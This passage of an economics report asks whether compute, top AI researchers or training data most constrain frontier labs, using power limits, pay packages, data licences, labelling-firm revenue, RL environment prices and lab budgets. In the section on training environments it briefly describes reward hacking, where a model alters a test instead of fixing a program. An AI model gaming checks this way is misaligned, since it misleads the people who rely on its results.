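The problem persisted in 2026 for at least some companies. In September, SpaceX's AI business was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). Estimates of a company's computing power can therefore be too high if they rely on chip deliveries.

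A shortage of power can also lower the MFU of chips that are running. GPUs slow down automatically to limit their power use and temperature, and Pedersen and colleagues show that their arithmetic speed falls in proportion. If a site with too little electricity runs all its GPUs 20% more slowly, an MFU of 40% becomes 32%, even though the site has no spare capacity. Useful work per megawatt is a better measure of efficiency in this case. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports Nvidia's estimate that as little as 60% of the power goes to actual AI work, with failures and restarts taking 10%. If so, preventing failures would ease a power shortage without a new power plant.

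### What internal data would add

Very few utilization figures for frontier labs are public. Google has published goodput for some of its Gemini models, and xAI's MFU was leaked. Alibaba's records are unusually detailed, but even they exclude the pretraining of its largest models, which typically runs on separate clusters.

Queue records would show which jobs are waiting, how large and urgent they are, and how much sooner they would finish with more GPUs. Runway already uses a similar calculation to serve its customers. Its software estimates how much one more GPU would shorten each model's longest waits, then assigns the GPU to the model where it would help most. A lab that did the same for experiments would have an estimate of the marginal product of compute, measured in researchers' waiting time. The discounts users accept for interruptible jobs, as at Alibaba, would add an internal price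 for guaranteed access.

Queue data would still miss some demand. The median job at Alibaba starts within a second, but departments cannot request more GPUs than their quotas allow, and researchers who expect a refusal may never propose an experiment. Records of rejected requests would help, and so would comparing the weeks before and after a large delivery of chips. If high-priority experiments quickly filled the new GPUs, compute had probably been holding research back. If the GPUs mostly ran low-priority jobs, the lab was more likely short of good ideas or of people to test them.

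## What does the pay of top AI researchers show?

A few AI researchers have received offers worth $100 million or more. These offers could mean that talent is the scarce input, but a lab might also pay this much because it has so much compute that a slightly better researcher would save it a lot of money, or because it wants a competitor's methods. Ordinary researchers' pay and hiring numbers help to separate these explanations. They suggest a severe shortage of a few hundred people with rare experience and a much milder shortage of everyone else.

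### Offers and hiring deals

In the summer of 2025, Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence lab, with signing bonuses reported to be as high as $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) compares what three companies said about this figure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Meta was making offers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann agreed that the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value that companies were creating. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus, saying the figure combined several kinds of compensation. Meta had a reason to play the figure down, since its existing staff might have asked for the same.

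The payout from the largest packages also depends on how long the recruit stays. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that a researcher whose Meta package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026 after a year. If a package like this pays out evenly over five years, someone who leaves after one year collects a fifth of it.

Some companies in effect buy a start-up for its staff by hiring its leaders and paying it for a licence to its technology. Google's 2024 deal with the chatbot company Character.AI reportedly cost about $2.7 billion. It brought back Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that he had left Google again by the summer of 2026. In 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired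 its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

These sums also paid for a licence or a stake, and much of the money went to investors, so they are not salaries. The structure of the deals is more informative. Buyers take a few people and often leave the rest behind, and ordinary employees' stock options may then become worthless. A buyer that was short of research staff in general would want to keep the whole team.

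### What Anthropic's staff cost

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir calculates that this comes to $106,920 per worker a month, or almost $1.3 million a year. This average covers about 5,300 people, including salespeople and lawyers, so it is not a measure of researchers' pay alone.

A large part of the cost is probably stock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) puts Anthropic's stock-based compensation at $1.07 billion for the quarter. If the $1.7 billion includes this amount, stock makes up 63% of it, and the rest comes to about $475,000 per worker a year. If it doesn't, the average worker costs $1.3 million a year before stock and about $2.1 million with it. The $475,000 figure is more plausible, because junior research scientists at OpenAI and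 Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI.

The accounting cost of stock can rise even if researchers don't become scarcer. Under American rules, a company generally values a stock award when granting it, then spreads that value over the years the employee takes to earn it. Suppose a lab gives each new researcher 40,000 shares, earned over four years. At $10 a share, the award adds $100,000 a year to the lab's costs. At $83, the price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it adds $830,000 a year. If the lab instead fixes the dollar value of the award, it grants fewer shares as the price rises, so its costs stay the same. An outsider therefore needs to know how many shares a typical recruit receives.

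These costs exclude gains after the grant date, which can be far larger. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's employees held $232 billion of stock at $83 a share, or about $44 million each. The average is misleading because early hires own so much of the total. At least 400 of them hold $100 million or more. If the $232 billion also includes the seven founders, whose stakes are worth about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else falls to $17.5 million. Most of this wealth is a return on joining a successful company early, so it doesn't measure what Anthropic would have to pay to recruit the same people today.

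When investors raise a lab's valuation, its researchers become more expensive for other labs to hire because they would forfeit more valuable stock by leaving. A researcher who would lose $20 million of unvested stock needs roughly that much from a new employer to break even. Part of a $100 million offer may therefore replace stock that the recruit would lose.

Anthropic also recorded a $1.96 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations, more than its whole personnel bill for the quarter. Counting this as pay would raise the average monthly cost per worker to about $230,000. The size of the charge probably reflects the value of Anthropic's shares more than the market for researchers.

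### The case that talent is scarce

Pay rises fastest when demand for workers grows and their supply cannot. Chip companies can expand output within a few years, but researchers learn to manage very large training runs mainly by working on them, and only a few companies have enough chips for such runs. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes a recruiter who estimates that only 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining project. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began recruiting such people seriously in 2024, its list had a few hundred names.

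In the earlier supply-and-demand example for compute, doubling demand raised the price by 41%. If the number of qualified researchers is fixed, the same increase in demand doubles their pay.

The companies bidding for these researchers also have plenty of money. Anthropic's entire personnel bill for the third quarter was about 1% of its $146.6 billion in available cash and credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Several such companies are competing for the same researchers, so salary budgets do little to limit the bidding.

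Much of the resulting pay is economic rent. Suppose that 200 researchers would do the same jobs for $1 million a year each, but bidding raises their pay to $14 million. The extra $2.6 billion a year buys no more research in the short run. The high pay still shows that these researchers are scarce, since a lab would value another one at about $14 million a year. Over time, it also encourages more students to enter the field, though few of them will get to run a large training project.

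### How abundant compute raises pay

A researcher who makes $5 billion of compute 1% more productive is worth $50 million to a lab. More generally,

value = g × C,

where g is the proportional improvement and C is the cost of the compute that it affects. The sums involved at a leading lab are this large. Anthropic's short-term compute alone cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A 1% improvement across its whole compute bill of $9.9 billion would have saved $99 million in three months.

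The same reasoning is common in China. Wei Xiaokang, an AI entrepreneur who used to run recruitment at ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan, argues that 100 million yuan a year is not expensive for a top researcher, because companies spend tens of billions of yuan on training models (凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵* (2026)). On a training budget of 10 billion yuan, a 1% improvement in efficiency would cover that salary.

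This calculation can easily overstate a researcher's value, because an improvement counts only until the lab would have made it anyway. If a colleague would have had the same idea three months later, a researcher who saves 1% of $5 billion a year is worth $12.5 million, not $50 million. If ten people made the improvement together, it is also worth less per person.

C is the number of chips multiplied by their rental price, so a researcher's value in dollars doubles if either one doubles. If the lab gets twice as many chips at the same price, compute has become more plentiful and researchers are probably scarcer relative to it. But if the price doubles and the lab has the same number of chips, compute has become scarcer. Rising pay can therefore result from a compute shortage, which is why the formula introduced earlier uses researchers' pay relative to the price of compute.

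### Small differences in skill

Large budgets can also turn a slight advantage in skill into an enormous pay premium, as the economist Sherwin Rosen showed for "superstars" in 1981. Suppose researcher A would make a lab's compute 1% more productive, and researcher B would make it 0.9% more productive. Two labs each have $10 billion of compute, and people like B are plentiful enough that either lab can hire one for $1 million.

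Suppose researcher A is worth $100 million to each of two labs, and researcher B is worth $90 million. A lab that hires B for $1 million gains $89 million, so it would pay up to $11 million for A. Bidding between the labs therefore raises A's pay to $11 million, which is eleven times B's, though A is worth only about 11% more.

If one of the labs had only $1 billion of compute, it would value A at $10 million and B at $9 million. It would stop bidding for A at $2 million, so the larger lab could hire A for slightly more than that. A's pay therefore depends on how much compute the second-richest bidder has. When another wealthy company starts bidding, as Meta did in 2025, the pay of the best researchers can multiply even if their number and abilities stay the same.

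High pay of this kind shows that both labs prefer A to B, but not that either is short of researchers, because there are plenty of people like B who could each do 90% as much as A. The example assumes that labs can recognise a 0.1-point difference in advance. In practice, labs have to judge researchers by their past projects, which usually had many contributors.

### Buying know-how and weakening rivals

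Some companies pay researchers for what they already know. 智能涌现 describes Chinese companies hiring researchers for their "recipes", such as the right model size, the mix of training data and the tricks that make a training run succeed. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even 100 million. A recruit who can rule out two approaches that would have cost 50 million yuan each saves the company enough to cover a pay package of 100 million.

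ByteDance reportedly paid more than 10 million yuan a year for Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's work on models that combine text with images and other media. He reportedly made a rapid advance that led to Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. Companies can sometimes learn a competitor's methods without hiring anyone, because some candidates reveal them in job interviews.

If high pay reflects demand for know-how rather than a general shortage of researchers, the first recruit from a successful team should be worth much more than the second, who knows mostly the same things. Their knowledge should also lose its value once competitors catch up. Epoch AI notes that several labs produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for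 predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A lab that pays for know-how is short of ideas, and a competitor's detailed technical report might help it as much as another recruit.

A lab may also pay to keep a researcher away from its rivals. 宁明亮Seerning argues that buyers base their offers on what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. If a researcher would add $20 million to one lab's value, and working for a rival would cost that lab another $30 million in lost customers, the lab would pay up to $50 million. Most of that would go towards keeping the researcher from the rival, which would do little for the progress of the industry as a whole. Such pay also depends on which skills labs are currently competing for, so it could fall sharply if a different skill became critical, even if the researcher was as good as before.

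### Pay below the top

If labs needed many more researchers of every kind, pay and hiring would rise at all levels. If they were mainly competing for stars, recipes or defensive advantages, top pay would rise faster than other pay, and ordinary candidates would struggle to find jobs. 智能涌现 gives the most detailed account of pay at different levels, based largely on interviews with recruiters and employees in China. The dollar amounts below assume seven yuan to the dollar.

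| Group in China | Pay in yuan | Pay in dollars | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top researchers | Over 100 million a year | Over $14 million | A few per company |
| Well-known specialists | Over 10 million a year | Over $1.4 million | 10–20 per large company |
| Best new graduates | 5 million or more a year | $710,000 or more | Dozens per company |
| Ordinary researchers | 2–3 million a year | $290,000–430,000 | The largest group |
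| Best-paid doctoral interns | 5,000–6,000 a day | $710–860 a day | – |

Pay also rose below the top. An ordinary researcher at a large company would now expect at least 2 million yuan, up from 1 million a year earlier. The best-paid doctoral interns now earn about 10,000 yuan in two days, which was the average monthly pay for doctoral interns two years earlier. Superstar effects among a few leaders cannot explain a rise this broad.

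Hiring, however, suggests an oversupply of researchers. Wei says that some graduates with papers at leading conferences and internships at top model companies could hardly get an interview in 2026. In his view, people who can open up new research directions are always scarce, but there are already too many candidates even among the top 100 in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. He expects only seven or eight Chinese companies to still be developing foundation models next year. Wei runs an AI company and is urging researchers to move from foundation models to applications, so he may have an interest in making job prospects in foundation models look poor.

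Both accounts could be accurate. Companies may have become more selective, so that today's "ordinary researcher" has rarer experience than last year's. This is more likely than a fall in supply, the usual explanation when pay rises and hiring falls, because there is no sign that China has fewer qualified graduates than before. Greater selectivity would raise average pay even if no individual candidate could get more. But some individuals did get more, such as a researcher whose pay went from 1 million to 3 million yuan when he changed jobs.

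Hiring numbers for American companies also suggest that high offers mostly move people between companies. Over one year Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures from People in AI cited by 宁明亮Seerning. Its high offers may have improved the quality of its staff or prevented a larger decline, but the number of research scientists did not grow. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and the median researcher had been there for less than ten months.

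Even at Anthropic, staff grew more slowly than spending on compute. 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expense rose by 382% in the year to the third quarter. If its research staff grew by 150% over about the same period, spending on compute per researcher nearly doubled. We would expect this if good researchers are harder to find than chips. But Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its compute expense, so much of the additional compute probably went to customers.

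Anthropic does not seem to lack applicants. Its recruits in 2026 included Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission. So Anthropic is probably paying many recruits more than it needs to, perhaps because its stock awards have become so valuable. It could still be short of the few people it most wants.

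Outside the leading labs, the premiums are much smaller. In the autumn of 2026, the American start-up Serval was trying to fill 100 engineering jobs and offered a $30,000 signing bonus, another $30,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, and a $10,000 holiday (Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026)). The signing bonus suggests that engineers are somewhat hard to hire, but the bonuses attributed to Meta are over 3,000 times larger. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports that competition in Israel has pushed AI researchers' salaries as high as 90,000 shekels a month, or almost 1.1 million a year, plus stock options.

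### American and Chinese laboratories

Researchers' pay differs less between American and Chinese labs than spending on compute does. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn only about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. DeepSeek pays its junior researchers 50,000–100,000 yuan a month, with 14 months' pay a year, or $100,000–200,000 a year.

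The $50 million calculation fits top researchers much better than junior ones. A lab can usually replace a junior researcher with a similar one, so it only has to pay the going rate, however much compute that person uses. But someone who leads a training run affects billions of dollars of compute and is hard to replace.

Top pay seems to depend more on the employer's wealth than on its country. In China, packages of 100 million yuan (about $14 million) appeared in 2025, when Tencent and other companies stepped up their hiring. Tencent's capital spending in a single quarter was 52.8 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion). A $100 million package from Meta, spread over four years, would come to $25 million a year, less than twice the top Chinese packages. The reported $1 billion package would far exceed them over any normal period.

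Pay for ordinary researchers in China, at $290,000–430,000, is also close to the American figure for juniors. The comparison is rough, because some Chinese packages include stock options and bonuses, and DeepSeek pays less than the big technology companies. American labs still attract Chinese researchers. Most who join American institutions stay, which Epoch AI attributes partly to pay. Access to much more compute may also matter, since it lets them run experiments that would be impossible elsewhere.

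### What researchers say

One can also ask researchers what limits their work instead of inferring scarcity from their pay. The largest attempt, a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that talent was the main constraint. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*).

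If the budget of their current project doubled, about 52% of researchers surveyed would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy more or better compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data. This comes close to a test of which input is the main constraint. In addition, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

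Researchers also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. But 76% had revised a project at least sometimes in the previous two years because they did not have enough compute. While 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, only 40% expected it to do so over the next one. The corresponding share for better algorithms rose from 31% to 53%.

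These answers are weak evidence about frontier labs. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities, and only 84 people worked at companies with more than 500 employees. Gelles and colleagues had contact details for about 31,000 people, and fewer than 2% of them answered. The survey also took place months before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer researchers worked on large language models.

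University researchers may not pay the full cost of their compute. Of the academics, 82% used their own institution's machines for at least some of their work, and cloud companies often give universities a discount. Someone whose employer has already bought the GPUs would naturally spend extra money on an assistant, but a lab that rents its chips at the market rate faces a different choice.

In CSET's survey, the researchers who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it in the future and were more likely to make it their top budget priority. This may partly reflect self-selection, since people who like large experiments choose fields that require them. But staff at frontier labs use far more compute than almost anyone in the survey. The survey's highest category began at 500,000 GPU-hours for a researcher's most compute-intensive project in five years. xAI's fleet of about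 500,000 GPUs could supply that in one hour.

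## What do data licences and data-labelling contracts show?

Labs license existing material such as news archives, pay experts to write or grade examples, and buy training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. The markets for expert work and environments seem to have grown fastest in 2026. But a high estimate of what all the labs spend on data in a year is about the same as Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter. Such low spending could mean that data is plentiful, that the most useful data is not for sale, or that labs make it themselves.

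### Licences for existing material

The table lists some of the main deals for published material. The details come from *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026), *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) and *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

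| Buyer | Seller | Sum | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The New York Times | $100 million | – |
| OpenAI | News Corp, 2024 | $250 million | Five years |
| Meta | News Corp, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | – |
| Amazon | Reach, 2026 | Depends on use | – |
| Meta | Condé Nast, 2026 | Undisclosed | Several years |
| Anthropic | Associated Press, 2026 | Undisclosed | – |

Websites whose users write the content also sell data licences. The forum Reddit disclosed in its 2024 share prospectus that it had signed licences worth $203 million over two to three years. The review site Yelp has a newer deal with OpenAI. Mumsnet, a British forum for parents, is suing OpenAI.

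These sums are not typical. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, calls News Corp's deal with OpenAI an exception. Rob Kelly, who keeps the list of 99 deals that The Media Copilot discusses, says that big publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want readers to discover them, while mid-sized ones have neither advantage. If he is right, fees depend on a publisher's bargaining position as well as on how much a model learns from its articles.

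The published terms leave out the size of the archive, which is needed to calculate a price per article. If OpenAI's $250 million covered 10 million News Corp articles of about 1,000 tokens each, the price would be $25 an article, or 2.5 cents a token. With 50 million articles, it would be $5 an article, or half a cent a token. Both figures overstate the price of training data because they count the whole fee as payment for training.

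### What else a licence buys

Much of the money pays for access to current articles when a chatbot answers a question. By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas training is now the emphasis in 40–50%. The comparison overstates the change, since a deal can include training without emphasising it, but newer contracts also suggest a shift away from training. Yahoo has joined a collective licence that pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their work (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). A publisher might earn less when the product checks a fact against an article than when it uses the article in other ways, and the payment also depends on whether the publisher is credited as a source. Anthropic first paid a news publisher around election night in November 2026, when an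 archive would have been little help to users who wanted results.

A licence can also end or prevent a lawsuit. Publishers and other copyright owners have brought around a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023. The Brazilian newspaper Folha dropped its claim when it signed a commercial agreement with OpenAI. Kelly expects The New York Times to settle too, because OpenAI will want to resolve the case before it goes public.

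News Corp licensed its material to both OpenAI and Meta, so a desire to keep that material from rivals can't explain much of its licensing income. Some publishers are paid partly in kind. They may get to use the lab's technology in their own products or gain customers through the chatbot, as Yelp does from a button that lets users request a quote from a plumber.

The total price of a licence can reveal little about the value of training on the data, as an invented example shows. A lab is negotiating a one-year licence to an archive of articles. It values training on the archive at $5 million and live access at $25 million. The licence would also remove a 10% chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit, which is worth another $20 million, so the lab would pay up to $50 million. If a court then rules that training on the archive is lawful, the lab would pay at most $30 million, though the articles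 are just as useful for training as before.

### The authors' settlement

The largest known payment for books came from a lawsuit. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them.

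The settlement works out to roughly $3,100 per book. If the average book has 100,000 words and the average word is 1.3 tokens, Anthropic is paying 2.4 cents a token. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would cost about $360 billion, far more than any lab could afford.

The settlement cost about 6,000 times as much per book as the compute needed to train on one. Training a model with 400 billion parameters takes about 2.4 trillion operations per token, so one pass through a 130,000-token book takes an H100 about 13 minutes at an MFU of 40%. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, that costs 51 cents.

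The $3,100 per book is a payment for piracy. An earlier judge in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had acquired millions of them wrongfully. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so Anthropic faced a theoretical maximum of $72 billion, and the agreed payment is about four times the minimum. Buying one copy of each book covered by the agreement at $20 would have cost less than $10 million. Neither the payment nor the cost of buying the books measures how much worse Anthropic's model would have been without them.

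### Payments to experts

Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit people to write examples and judge models' answers. Much of this work used to be simple labelling, but labs now want lawyers, doctors and researchers to assess realistic professional tasks. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge's 2024 revenue was more than $1 billion and Scale's was $870 million. Scale has since lost important contracts with Google and OpenAI, according to Dataconomy.

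The most detailed recent figures are for Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

| Mercor | Figure |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million |
| Share from developers of foundation models | 91% |
| Share paid to contractors | About two-thirds |
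| Annualised revenue, June 2026 | $2 billion |
| Forecast annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $2.8 billion |
| Gross margin, 2025 | About 27% |
| Gross margin, second quarter of 2026 | 33% |

June's revenue of about $167 million was 63% above the monthly average for the half-year, which suggests that demand was growing quickly. 茄子 also gives a year-on-year growth rate of 70%, but this is hard to reconcile with the statement that Mercor earned more in six months than in all of 2025. Both could be true only if revenue fell by at least 30% between the first and second halves of 2025. The 70% is more likely to be growth from the previous half-year.

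Revenue alone does not show that experts are scarce, because it is price multiplied by quantity. A 70% rise in Mercor's revenue could come from selling more hours of work at the same hourly rate, which would mean experts are easy to find, or from selling the same number of hours at a higher rate, which would mean they are hard to find. The available evidence is closer to the first case. Mercor's network has more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, and its gross margin has widened. A company that had to outbid others for its contractors would normally struggle to widen its margin. The network may still contain very few people with the rarest skills.

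Individual suppliers also seem replaceable. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. Investors still put $750 million into Mercor in November at a valuation of $20 billion, double the figure a year earlier. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), written by Mercor's chief executive, says that big technology companies and Fortune 500 firms now buy the services Mercor developed for frontier labs. Mercor expects labs to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, so its growth will be a poorer guide to what labs need.

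Chinese labs also use American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms. China has plenty of educated workers, so these labs may be paying partly for the suppliers' knowledge of what American labs train on. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 to win more customers in the region, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

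### Training environments

An environment gives a model a task, some software to work with and a way to score the result automatically. One early product was a copy of a popular website on which an AI agent could practise ordering food. SemiAnalysis reports that such copies often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT agent. Five hundred copies would cost a lab $10 million, paid once. If developers can build 200 tasks on each site, each task costs $100.

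Later purchases seem to be much larger. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, draws on interviews with 18 people at labs and environment companies, and also cites a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would buy 50,000 copied websites, so Anthropic was probably planning to buy more complicated products. According to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许超's account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, the price of a single good software engineering task reached five figures in 2026.

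One reason to pay so much is that a bad task wastes the compute a lab spends on it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* values compute at the price xAI charged for its Grok 4 model, $15 per million output tokens. One attempt at a difficult software task produced about 100,000 tokens, worth $1.50. If a lab makes 64 attempts each time it uses a task, and uses the task five times, the compute is worth

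64 × 5 × $1.50 = $480.

Mechanize expected attempts to become about five times longer within a year, which would raise the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading labs to pay more for them. The calculation also doesn't prove that a lab should spend as much on a task as on the compute for it. By the cost-share rule, equal spending is right only if 1% more spending on tasks would improve the model as much as 1% more compute.

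The argument does show that scarce compute can raise the price of data. 许超 gives a gross margin of more than 85% on labs' sales of model access to businesses and developers. At that margin, tokens that sell for $480 cost the lab less than $72 to produce. A lab with idle chips would lose only that production cost on a bad task, but one turning customers away would lose $480 in sales. The second lab should be willing to pay more for reliable tasks, even if their data is equally good.

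Reliable tasks are hard to make in large numbers. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the test instead of fixing the fault. Barber and Denain's interviewees called this a major concern and said that preventing it takes many rounds of revision. They also found it hard to manage more task builders without letting quality fall.

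### Why is data's share of spending so small?

There is no good public figure for what labs spend on data. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates and suggest building partial ones from the accounts of suppliers such as Surge and Scale. Mercor's figures allow one such estimate. If its annualised revenue rises steadily from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion in December, it will earn about $1.8 billion in 2026. About $1.65 billion of that will come from model developers if their share stays at 91%.

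The SemiAnalysis discussion puts the labs' combined data budgets for 2026 at more than $10 billion. Mercor would account for up to a sixth of that, which is plausible given the number of other suppliers. But Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter alone was about as large as these combined budgets, so data must be a small part of the industry's recorded costs.

Labs evidently expect some additional data to be very valuable, since they pay five-figure prices for single tasks. If such data were abundant, labs would gain little from having more of it and would not pay much. That may be the case for ordinary web text.

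A low spending share can also mean that labs cannot buy more of the data they need. They collected most of their web text without paying for it, so it adds almost nothing to recorded spending, however much it contributes to the model. Once a lab has used all the good text it can find, another trillion tokens of similar quality might be worth billions of dollars, but nobody can sell them. Data's share of spending would then stay near zero even if a shortage of text were limiting progress. Kelly doubts that labs have reached this point, since people record more of the world every year, from phone videos to the cameras at Madison Square Garden, though much of that material may be a poor substitute for careful writing or expert reasoning.

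Some of the cost of data may also be recorded as compute or staff spending, because labs use their own chips to generate synthetic examples and their own researchers to filter text and design tasks. A lab that spends $10 billion on compute, $2 billion on staff and $500 million on outside data would appear to spend 4% of its total on data. If a tenth of its compute and staff time also went into making data, the true cost would be $1.7 billion, or 14%. Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between compute and data even less clear, because it turns compute directly into training data. Spending on expert data also pays for some compute. TrustList reports that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on salaries, though the salary figure probably leaves out its contractors' pay.

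How much these hidden costs matter depends on what drove past progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, through better filtering and heavy spending on data for the later stages of training. If he is right, some of the high pay described earlier is for knowing how to make good data. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho and others, who conclude that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as adding data, so better methods can stretch the existing supply and a shortage need not hold models back.

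### Which kind of data is scarce now?

The shift in spending is weak evidence that archives have lost their value. Labs already hold copies of much published text, and the ruling in the Anthropic case suggests that they may train on lawfully acquired books without a licence. Either would reduce payments for training rights even if the text still improved models. The newer licences for live access help a finished model answer questions, so they aren't evidence about training data.

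The growth of expert work and environments is better evidence. More than 35 companies have started selling environments, and labs are buying more of the best tasks at higher prices, so demand must have grown. The reason is partly commercial, since programming accounts for more than 70% of frontier labs' revenue from selling model access, according to 许超. Barber and Denain also found growing demand for office work such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, where labs hope to win more customers.

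Still, a $10,000 task in 2026 is a different product from a $500 task in 2025. If the earlier one took an expert five hours to build and the later one takes 100, both cost $100 an hour, and the expert's time is no scarcer than before. A rise in the hourly rate for the same kind of expert would be much stronger evidence of a shortage, as would a rise in the price of tasks that take equally long to build and pass the same checks for reward hacking.

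Labs seem most short of people who can turn professional work into tasks that a computer can score reliably. That shortage may not last long in programming, where tests are easy to run, suppliers are multiplying and AI systems can help write new environments. It could last longer in fields such as law or scientific research, where experts may disagree about the right answer or learn it only years later.

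## What do laboratory budgets show?

A lab's accounts record its spending on chips, staff and data, so detailed accounts would provide the spending shares that the cost-share rule requires. Few labs publish enough detail, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the division of research spending among inputs one of the biggest unknowns in their field. The available figures suggest that compute makes up more than half of research spending, and that labs use most of their research compute for work other than training the finished models.

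### Research compute and staff

Epoch AI breaks down the operating costs of three companies. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
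| Research compute as a share of research compute and staff | 59% | 75% | 72% |
| Research compute as a share of all costs except inference | 59% | 51% | 60% |

The two Chinese companies seem to rely more on compute than Anthropic does only when their costs are limited to research compute and staff. Anthropic's $2.9 billion is what remains after subtracting both kinds of compute from its total costs, so it includes marketing, offices and purchased data as well as pay. Counting the Chinese companies' costs the same way lowers their compute shares to 51% and 60%, which removes the apparent difference.

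Research compute's share of Anthropic's combined spending on research compute and researchers could be well above or below 59%. If only half of the $2.9 billion went to researchers, the share was 74%. But the $9.7 billion total may be too low, because Epoch AI derived it from a forecast loss before interest, tax and depreciation, and companies often leave stock awards out of such forecasts. Another $1 billion of stock would reduce the share from 59% to 51%.

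The Chinese figures cover only six or nine months, so one large project can change the result. Denain and Wu count $216 million of research compute at Z.ai in the year to June 2025. If their figure is comparable with the $183 million in the table, Z.ai spent only $33 million in the first six months of that period. With staff costs of $50 million, compute's share would have been 40% in those months, rather than 72%. But the two sets of figures don't match perfectly. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu give $141 million for a full year, slightly less than the table gives for nine months of it. Z.ai's figure also covers only computing services bought from other companies, so it leaves out research on hardware Z.ai owns or leases.

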